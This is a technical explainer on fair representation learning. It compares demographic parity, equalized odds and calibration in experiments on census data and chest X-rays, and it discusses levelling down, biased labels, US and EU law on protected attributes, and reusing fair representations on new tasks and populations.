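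$$E[Y - R \mid A = 1] - E[Y - R \mid A = 0] = \pi_1 - \pi_0.$$

### Experiments on census data and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues measured these effects on five tabular datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census, crime in US communities and credit card defaults in Taiwan. They made four versions of each. One kept the natural base rates, one equalised them, and the other two removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. They trained 1,800 models on these data, mostly using the normalizing flows of Balunović and colleagues.

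Another 60 models used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to detect fluid in the lungs (edema) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Sex was the protected attribute. The main comparison again used flows, because adversarial training on these images had left sex almost fully detectable.

The next table shows the results after removing half the positive cases from the lower-prevalence group. In the Dutch data, the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. After the removal, 20% of women and 62% of men have one. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups' averages of $Y - R$.

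| Task | Training | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Marginal | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
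| Cardiomegaly | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Marginal | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap but greatly widened the equalized-odds gap and reduced AUROC by 0.19. Men and women both got an average score of about 0.4, which was roughly 22 points too high for women and too low for men. Class-conditional invariance kept almost all the predictive quality but barely reduced the parity gap.

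The calibration gaps under marginal invariance are close to what the formula predicts. In the Dutch data, the base rates differ by 42 points and the calibration gap is 44 points. The corresponding figures are 10 and 10 points for edema, and 8 and 7 points for cardiomegaly. The ordinary Dutch model was already poorly calibrated by group, probably because its features only partly reveal sex. The ordinary X-ray models were well calibrated, and X-rays reveal sex almost perfectly.

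Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by only about 0.01 on the X-rays. The groups' base rates were closer together than in the Dutch data, but the training also hid sex less effectively. Probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 on the Dutch data.

Marginal invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap on the X-rays, even though the two criteria conflict. For edema, the gap was only 0.02 at half strength, and it rose to 0.05 as the parity gap approached zero. Enforcing invariance probably shrank the ordinary model's difference in error rates between groups at first, then reversed it at full strength.

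Marginal invariance widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets, all except COMPAS. But the size of the gap depends on the threshold. On Adult, it was 0.40 at the threshold the researchers chose for each model, but only 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5, where the model gave few people a positive decision.

The evidence for class-conditional invariance is also less consistent than the table suggests. In a list of individual runs in the paper's appendix, the method has an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data. On Adult, the gaps in that list are above 0.4, while the main results report 0.08. The runs may come from different settings, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

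### Which losses post-processing shares

Parikh and colleagues also aligned the finished scores of the ordinary Dutch model without changing its representation. The parity gap again fell to 0.01, and the calibration gap was 0.44, the same as with the aligned representation. The equalized-odds gap was 0.26 instead of 0.31, and AUROC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. On these data, post-processing therefore avoided about half the loss of predictive quality, but almost none of the damage to calibration and equalized odds.

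Matsui Smola and Smola prove a limit that applies to every method. For yes-or-no decisions, let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in selection rates and $\rho$ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Then in each group $a$,

$$|\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{FPR}_a| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|\pi_0 - \pi_1|}.$$

The left side measures how well the decisions separate positive from negative cases. Suppose the base rates are 20% and 62%, and a rule that satisfies parity exactly selects 75% of positive cases and 25% of negative cases in one group. Then the true positive rates or the false positive rates must differ between the groups by at least $0.42 \times 0.5 = 21$ percentage points.

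Real methods can lose more than this. Matsui Smola and Smola tested adversarial, variational and prototype-based representations on Adult, COMPAS and newer census data from California. Most results fell well short of the limit, so those representations gave up more predictive quality than their level of fairness required.

### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap between groups by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to harm that helps nobody, which they call levelling down. They imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients whose cases are uncertain, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developers can close it by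 flagging fewer white patients, but this leaves more cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this to developers choosing the most accurate model that satisfies equality. Reversing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such decisions, so the most accurate solution usually moves the groups' rates towards each other. When they ran a standard fairness toolkit on Adult, it closed each gap by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Reports that give only the gap don't show this, so an auditor should publish each group's rates as well.

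Equalized odds can also level down, because the group that is harder to predict limits the results for everyone. In Matsui Smola and Smola's experiments, the whole loss from making error rates exactly equal fell on the group that was easier to predict.

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain selection rate or true positive rate. Lowering a group's rate never helps to meet them. Among the 200 invented applicants, the lender originally selected 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. Selecting 50% of each group takes loans away from 25 people in group 1. With a minimum of 75%, the lender approves 50 more people in group 0 than it originally did, and nobody loses a loan. Expected accuracy is 65% under both policies, but with the minimum the lender makes 150 loans instead of 100 and expects 60 defaults instead of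 35.

A developer can do the same for whole scores by raising the lower group's scores to match the higher group's at each rank. This prevents harm only if the lender can afford the extra loans. If it has to raise the threshold to stay within its budget, some people in the higher group lose loans.

When a good is scarce, one group can gain only if the other loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage. For example, a college that has spent far more on men's sport than on women's may be unable to afford the higher amount for both, so cutting men's spending could be justified. Cancer detection is different, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't require missing another's.

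### Different treatment of similar people

Rank matching can give two people with the same original score different new scores because they belong to different groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable when a developer adjusts unequal scores as little as possible to make them independent of the group, because the adjustment must depend on group membership.

Encoders that don't read the protected attribute can have a similar effect. Parikh and colleagues note that if a disease looks different in two groups, hiding the group from the model can require it to treat patients with similar bodies differently. They contrast this with a model whose prediction stays the same when only a person's group changes. Such a model treats similar people alike but can still give groups different average scores. This approach is hard to apply in medicine because changing a patient's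 sex would also change their anatomy and the course of some diseases.

Class-conditional invariance can hide differences that matter medically. Suppose the severity of a disease ranges from 1 to 4 among ill people in group 0 and from 3 to 6 among ill people in group 1, with each level equally common within a group. If the encoder matches ill people across groups by severity rank, a patient with severity 2 in group 0 gets the same $Z$ as one with severity 4 in group 1. A doctor who sees only $Z$ can't tell which of them needs treatment sooner.

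Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that treating similar people alike can also perpetuate inequality when the features used to judge similarity reflect past bias.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Equalized odds and calibration both compare scores with recorded outcomes, so biased records can make fair decisions look unfair. In the earlier hiring example, recruiters overlook two thirds of the qualified people in group 1. An employer who selects exactly the qualified 30% of each group satisfies demographic parity, but the false positive rate calculated from the records is 0% in group 0 and 22% in group 1. The records list everyone selected from group 0 as qualified, but only a third of those selected from group 1. An audit based on these records would find large violations of both criteria even though every decision was right.

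A model trained for equalized odds on these records could satisfy the criterion perfectly by repeating the recruiters' decisions. Parikh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional invariance, but their conclusion is convincing only if the records are sound.

Demographic parity assumes that the groups would have equal base rates if the records were accurate. If 20% of group 1 were really qualified, parity would overcorrect. Some differences are real, such as the higher rate of breast cancer among women, and records alone can't show how much of a difference comes from bias.

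### When hiding the group can improve predictions

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when a fair representation can make predictions better. They divide the information in a medical image into features of the disease and features of the patient's group. A dataset is unbiased, in their sense, if the group features don't help to predict the label once the disease features are known. Three kinds of difference between groups can violate this:

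- Presentation: the same disease looks different.
- Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group.
- Annotation: doctors label the groups by different standards.

A fair representation provably can't improve predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. An ideal ordinary model uses group features only if they help predict the training labels. In that case they also help on the test data, so removing them makes predictions worse. If they don't help, the model already ignores them, and removing them changes nothing. Hiding the group can therefore help only when the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model is used.

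To test this, Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans. They treated the original data as unbiased, then added one of the three biases to one group's training images. Without an added bias, models with fair representations were never clearly more accurate than models trained the ordinary way. When models were trained on data with presentation bias and tested on the original data, fair representations helped the disadvantaged group, but only when a classifier could easily identify a patient's group from the images. When it couldn't, fair representations made predictions worse for both groups, perhaps because the features that indicate group and disease were hard to separate.

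Fair representations helped little under annotation bias, where the argument for parity is strongest. This result weakens the case for the method more than the case for parity, because removing group features doesn't correct the wrong labels the model learns from. The biases were also artificial. Jones and colleagues explain that a realistic test is difficult because it needs unbiased data, and anyone who had such data could train on them.

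### Matching only part of the distribution

These losses come from matching whole distributions, so a developer could try matching only averages. Parikh and colleagues retrained the last step of the Dutch model to equalise the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The averages matched, but the equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.06 to 0.08, slightly above the ordinary model's. The calibration gap rose to 0.41 at the strongest setting in their comparison.

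Matching only the top of the distribution is more promising when decisions depend only on high scores. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity at every threshold from $t_0$ upwards and allow the groups to differ below it. The developer also chooses the share $u_0$ of each group that scores at most $t_0$. If $Q_a(u)$ is the original score at rank $u$ in group $a$, and $p_b$ is group $b$'s share of the population, the new score is

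$$\begin{cases} \min\{t_0,\ Q_a(u)\} & \text{if } u \le u_0, \\ \max\{t_0,\ \sum_b p_b\, Q_b(u)\} & \text{if } u > u_0. \end{cases}$$

People in the lower part keep their scores, capped at $t_0$. People in the upper part get the rank-matched average, and if that is not above $t_0$, the method sets their score slightly above $t_0$.

For the two equally large groups in the earlier rank-matching example, $t_0 = 0.6$ and $u_0 = 50\%$ give these results:

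| Group | Original scores | Parity everywhere | Parity from 0.6 upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 |

The mean squared change in scores is half as large as with parity at every threshold. If the original scores were calibrated, the lower half of the scores still are. But a lender who later lowers the threshold to 0.5 selects 50% of group 0 and 75% of group 1.

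As with full rank matching, the adjustment needs each person's group but not their outcome, and the expected gap above $t_0$ shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Le Nhat and colleagues used data on law students, crime and California house prices to test a version that chooses $u_0$ automatically. As they raised $t_0$, prediction error fell from its level under full parity towards the unadjusted model's, while the largest gap over all thresholds grew.

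The method helps little when a lender only makes yes-or-no decisions at thresholds above $t_0$. Those decisions depend on the upper part of the distribution, where the groups still get identical scores and the conflicts with calibration and equalized odds remain. The method is more useful when the lower scores also matter, such as when a hospital uses them to plan routine care.

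## Who must know the protected attribute, and who can reuse the result?

Rank matching requires every new applicant's group, as do some learned representations, including the full 2013 method. A lender may be unable to collect this information, or the law may forbid using it. One advantage of a representation over an adjusted score is that one party can build it and others can train their own models on it. But the representation's fairness guarantee can fail when the population changes.

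### What each route needs

Every route needs $A$ at the design stage, because nobody can match two groups without knowing who belongs to which. The routes differ in what they need afterwards:

| Route | Data needed to design it | Data needed for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness penalty during training | $X$, $A$, $Y$ | $X$ |
| Representation, same encoder for everyone | $X$, $A$, usually $Y$ | $X$ |
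| Representation, encoder depends on the group | $X$, $A$, usually $Y$ | $X$, $A$ |
| Rank matching for demographic parity | $R$, $A$ | $R$, $A$ |
| Group thresholds for equalized odds | $R$, $A$, $Y$ | $R$, $A$ |
| Attribute-blind post-processing | $R$, $X$, $A$, $Y$ | $R$, $X$ |

Some representation learning methods need $A$ to encode new data, although descriptions often suggest that they use it only in training. The full version of the 2013 method uses distance weights that differ between groups, and the normalizing flows of Balunović and colleagues use a separate encoder for each group.

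### Using the attribute without being given it

An encoder that doesn't read $A$ may still use it by inferring it from the other features. In the synthetic example of Balunović and colleagues, multiplying one group's features by −1 hides which group a person belongs to. The second feature is centred on 3 in one group and on −3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign identifies the group correctly for 99.9% of people. An encoder that doesn't read $A$ can therefore do almost the same by multiplying both features by −1 whenever the second one is negative.

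Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found evidence that neural networks trained with a fairness penalty behave similarly. They trained networks to recognise one trait, such as smiling, in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for unequal selection rates between groups defined by a second, protected trait, such as gender. For each of 72 pairs of traits, they trained 12 networks with different weights on the penalty. They measured how accurately a linear probe could predict the protected trait from each network's last layer.

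For 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as the weight on fairness increased, and the trend was statistically significant for 62. In networks that predicted whether a photograph was labelled attractive, the probe's accuracy for gender rose by about 8 percentage points, to 98%. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the final scores. The most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to use a separate threshold for each group, and a network can do this only if it can distinguish the groups.

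To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses group membership openly. It has two outputs, a raw score $f(x)$ for the task and an estimate $g(x)$ of the person's group. Its decision depends on whether

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\, g(x) + a_2$$

is above zero. Suppose $g$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, $a_1 = -0.8$ and $a_2 = 0.3$. The network then selects women with $f > -0.3$ and men with $f > 0.5$. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers, so a developer can merge them into one. The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one, and nothing in its structure shows that it applies two thresholds.

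With suitable values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, this network reproduced the decisions of a penalised network about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's $g(x)$ with the median value for the other group. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest networks, whereas retraining with a different random start changed only about 7%. For an older method that relabels borderline training examples, up to 35% of decisions changed. When the penalty reduced the parity gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

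This evidence is indirect because they swapped the group in the imitation, not in the penalised network. They can't say which individuals a network treated differently, since retraining alone changes some decisions. They don't expect the same result for fair representation learning, which tries to remove information about the group from the last layer, but they didn't test it. They leave open whether such encoders infer the group in earlier layers, as the encoder in the synthetic example does.

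### US lending and employment law

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) and disparate impact (using a neutral practice that harms one group more). Group thresholds and rank matching use disparate treatment to reduce disparate impact.

In lending, the main federal rule is Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless other law permits or requires it. This appears to rule out using these attributes for group thresholds, rank matching or group-specific encoders.

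The rules for age are looser. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. Rank matching by age could still break this rule. If older applicants start with higher scores, matching lowers their scores because of their age.

According to the consumer advocacy group NCLC, Regulation B had contained an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a final rule of April 22, 2026 that removed this test and stated that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which are an exception to the general ban. It took effect on July 21. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows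 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

The new text could also affect attribute-blind methods. It permits neutral criteria unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. A lender who estimates each applicant's race from other features, then uses the estimate to close a gap between groups, seems to fit this description. It is less clear whether the description covers an encoder that only removes information about race. Regulation B also limits which protected information lenders can collect, so some may lack the data to train a fair model.

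Lenders still have legal reasons to reduce disparities. KPMG (2026) reports that, according to the CFPB, the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules, and predicts lawsuits against the federal change.

For employment, Lohaus and colleagues point to a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. It forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group. It also forbids adjusting test scores on these grounds, which is what rank matching does. Federal pressure to reduce disparate impact has weakened here too. According to NCLC, an executive order of April 2025 directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact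 from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks which infer the group are also likely to be unlawful in many situations. They say that the legal tests for disparate treatment assess systematic behaviour, and that these networks behave like one that openly uses different thresholds for different groups. A court might not be persuaded, because the researchers are computer scientists and their experiments used photographs of celebrities.

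### The EU's rule on sensitive data

Lohaus and colleagues note that EU law leaves more room to correct indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact. Developers also need permission to process the data this requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the rules on this in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment tools, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

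Sensitive data include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age, for which ordinary data protection rules apply. The permission has several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough for the purpose.
- The organisation must control access to the sensitive data and keep other parties from getting them.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

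The deletion rule suits methods that need $A$ only in training. It is harder to reconcile with rank matching by ethnicity, which needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the lender uses the score. The rule on access could stop a lender from sending ethnicity data to an outside organisation for encoding. Article 4a covers only data processing, so anti-discrimination law determines whether a lender may use different thresholds for different groups.

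The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* gives December 2, 2027 as the provisional deal's new date for stand-alone systems. According to the regulation's preamble, Article 4a should apply earlier so that developers can correct biases before the obligations begin.

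### One party builds, others use

Zemel and colleagues designed their method for two parties. An impartial party, such as a regulator, needs people's features $X$ and protected attribute $A$ to build the map from $X$ to $Z$. Vendors then train classifiers on their own outcomes, but may use only $Z$ as input. If $Z$ really hides group membership, a vendor can't discriminate by group even if it wants to.

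Post-processing can also be split between two parties. A vendor could send its scores to a trusted party that knows $A$ and get rank-matched scores back. But the vendor would need people's features to compute the original scores, and could use those features to discriminate in other decisions. The trusted party would also have to calculate a new map for every score.

Zemel and colleagues call their representation "composable" because vendors can apply any classifier to it. But combining two fair representations can produce an unfair one. Suppose $Z_1$ is a coin flip for each person, and $Z_2$ is the same flip for people in group 0 and the opposite for people in group 1. Each is independent of the group, but comparing them reveals everyone's group. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. Two sets of features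 can each rule out unfair classifiers, yet allow complete unfairness when a vendor combines them. A vendor who buys representations from two sources therefore needs a separate guarantee for the combination.

### Does fairness carry over to new tasks?

Zemel and colleagues tested reuse on the Adult dataset. They removed age from the features and trained a representation with sex as the protected attribute and income as the outcome. They then trained a linear model to predict age from the prototype probabilities. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model that used the original features, and its discrimination was more than 97% lower.

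The second result is less impressive than it seems, because discrimination again means the gap in mean scores, and the parity loss limits that gap for any linear model trained on the prototype probabilities, whatever the task. The test confirms that the parity loss stayed small on new people, but it doesn't show that selection rates matched at any threshold.

Madras and colleagues ran a larger test on insurance and medical records of over 60,000 patients from the Heritage Health dataset. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The original task was to predict whether a patient had a nonzero Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years. Each of the ten new tasks was to predict whether a patient would file an insurance claim for a particular kind of condition.

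They trained the encoder against an adversary for equalized odds on the original task. They also trained it to reconstruct the patients' features, because the adversary would otherwise remove everything irrelevant to that task. They then froze the encoder and trained a neural network on $Z$ for each new task, without any fairness step. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on other inputs. The next table averages their results over the ten tasks. The gap is the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates.

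| Input to the new classifier | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original features | 0.26 |
| Hidden layer of an ordinary network | 0.24 |
| Hidden layer of a network with a fairness penalty | 0.23 |
| $Z$ from training against an adversary that saw only predictions and outcomes | 0.25 |
| $Z$ from training against an adversary that saw $Z$ itself | 0.16 |

The last method had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, and Madras and colleagues describe it as only marginally less accurate than the other models. They report that it reduced the gap by about 20% on average compared with the original features, although the average reduction calculated from their results for the individual tasks is about 40%. The gap was still 0.44 on one task.

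The fairness penalty hardly helped on new tasks. This is consistent with what Lohaus and colleagues found, since a network that equalises its final scores by distinguishing between groups can satisfy the penalty without removing group information from its inner layers.

### Limits for unknown tasks

A $Z$ that is independent of the group guarantees demographic parity for every task, but equalized odds depends on the outcome $Y$, which is different for each task. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks (and not simply opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default) for the same population. If the groups have different base rates in at least one task, no representation can do all of the following:

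- allow perfect prediction in both tasks,
- guarantee equalized odds for every classifier in the first task,
- guarantee equalized odds for every classifier in the second task.

Suppose one vendor predicts who will repay a loan and another predicts who will renew an insurance policy. In group 0, 30% will repay, and in group 1, 60% will. Half of each group will renew. If $Z$ allows perfect prediction of both, the insurer could misuse it by selecting the people who will repay their loans. Its selection rates would then be 30% and 60%. Because half of each group will renew, this 30-point gap is the average of the gap among people who will renew and the gap among people who won't. At least one of those gaps must therefore be 30 points or more, which violates equalized odds for the renewal task.

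The theorem concerns protection against every possible misuse, which is a demanding standard. An honest insurer who used the same $Z$ to predict renewals perfectly would satisfy equalized odds. The theorem also doesn't rule out partial success, such as the smaller gaps that Madras and colleagues measured with imperfect predictions. *Fair Representation* (2021) has more positive results. It reports that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group fairness criteria when the usual conflicts between them don't arise, and it gives approximate guarantees when they do.

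### When the population changes

Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee even demographic parity for every population. Unless a classifier gives everyone the same decision, it must select some kind of person in one group and refuse some kind of person in the other. In a population that contains only these two kinds of people, the selection rates are 100% and 0%.

Such a population is unrealistic, but a change in base rates alone can create a gap. In the earlier hospital example, 20% of women and 40% of men were ill, and the score had the same distribution in both groups. Suppose the hospital got this score from a representation that hides sex, then shared the representation with a second hospital, where 30% of both women and men are ill. Suppose also that, within each sex, ill patients have the same distribution of features at both hospitals, and so do healthy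 patients.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients who score 0.6 | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy patients who score 0.6 | 30% | 13% |
| All patients who score 0.6, first hospital | 40% | 40% |
| All patients who score 0.6, second hospital | 45% | 33% |

In the second hospital, women and men are equally likely to be ill, but women are 12 percentage points more likely to get the high score. This is because the representation compensates for a difference in base rates that does not exist there. Rank matching would fail in the same way if the second hospital reused the first hospital's map.

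Class-conditional invariance would still hold after this change, because the distribution of $Z$ among ill patients doesn't depend on how many people are ill. But it can fail if the new population has different kinds of ill patients, for example if the men are more severely ill than before. Lechner and colleagues prove that equalized odds can't be guaranteed for every population either.

They also describe a representation built from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 and 37 applicants. They argue that parity fails because the ratio between the groups has changed. But parity compares the selection rate in one group with the rate in the other, so a change in the groups' sizes alone doesn't affect it. Parity can fail at the branch only if its applicants differ from the people in the same group used to build the representation, which can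 also happen by chance with so few applicants.

Small changes in the groups' distributions weaken the guarantee only slightly. Suppose the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of $Z$ was $d$, and each distribution has since moved by at most $\eta$ in the same distance. The gap in selection rates then can't exceed $d + 2\eta$ at any threshold. If the original guarantee was 5 percentage points and each group has moved by 3, the new limit is 11 points. To estimate the change, an auditor needs new data on $Z$ and $A$, but not on outcomes.

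### The work of readjusting

When a population changes, a lender can repair rank matching by using recent scores and group membership to recalculate the map. Repairing a representation takes more work. The trusted party has to retrain the encoder, which changes what each value of $Z$ means, so every vendor then has to retrain its classifier.

A lender that wants a stricter or looser fairness limit must retrain a model that uses a fairness penalty, and the new model may still miss the target. Lohaus and colleagues tried to reduce the parity gap by 80% in eight image tasks. The penalty succeeded in one task, relabelling in four, and group thresholds in all eight. Their two-output network also succeeded in all eight, and it needs only one training run. After training, a search over $a_1$ and $a_2$ finds the most accurate decisions for any permitted gap, and making those decisions doesn't require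 knowing anyone's group.

Which approach takes less work depends on whether tasks or fairness levels change more often. Suppose several vendors have five prediction tasks in total and want three levels of fairness for each. With representations, the trusted party trains three encoders and the vendors train 15 classifiers. With post-processing, the vendors train five models, and somebody who knows $A$ calculates 15 maps, which usually takes seconds. If a vendor adds a sixth task at one of the existing levels, it can train a classifier on the existing $Z$ without access to $A$, whereas post-processing would require $A$ again to calculate the new map.
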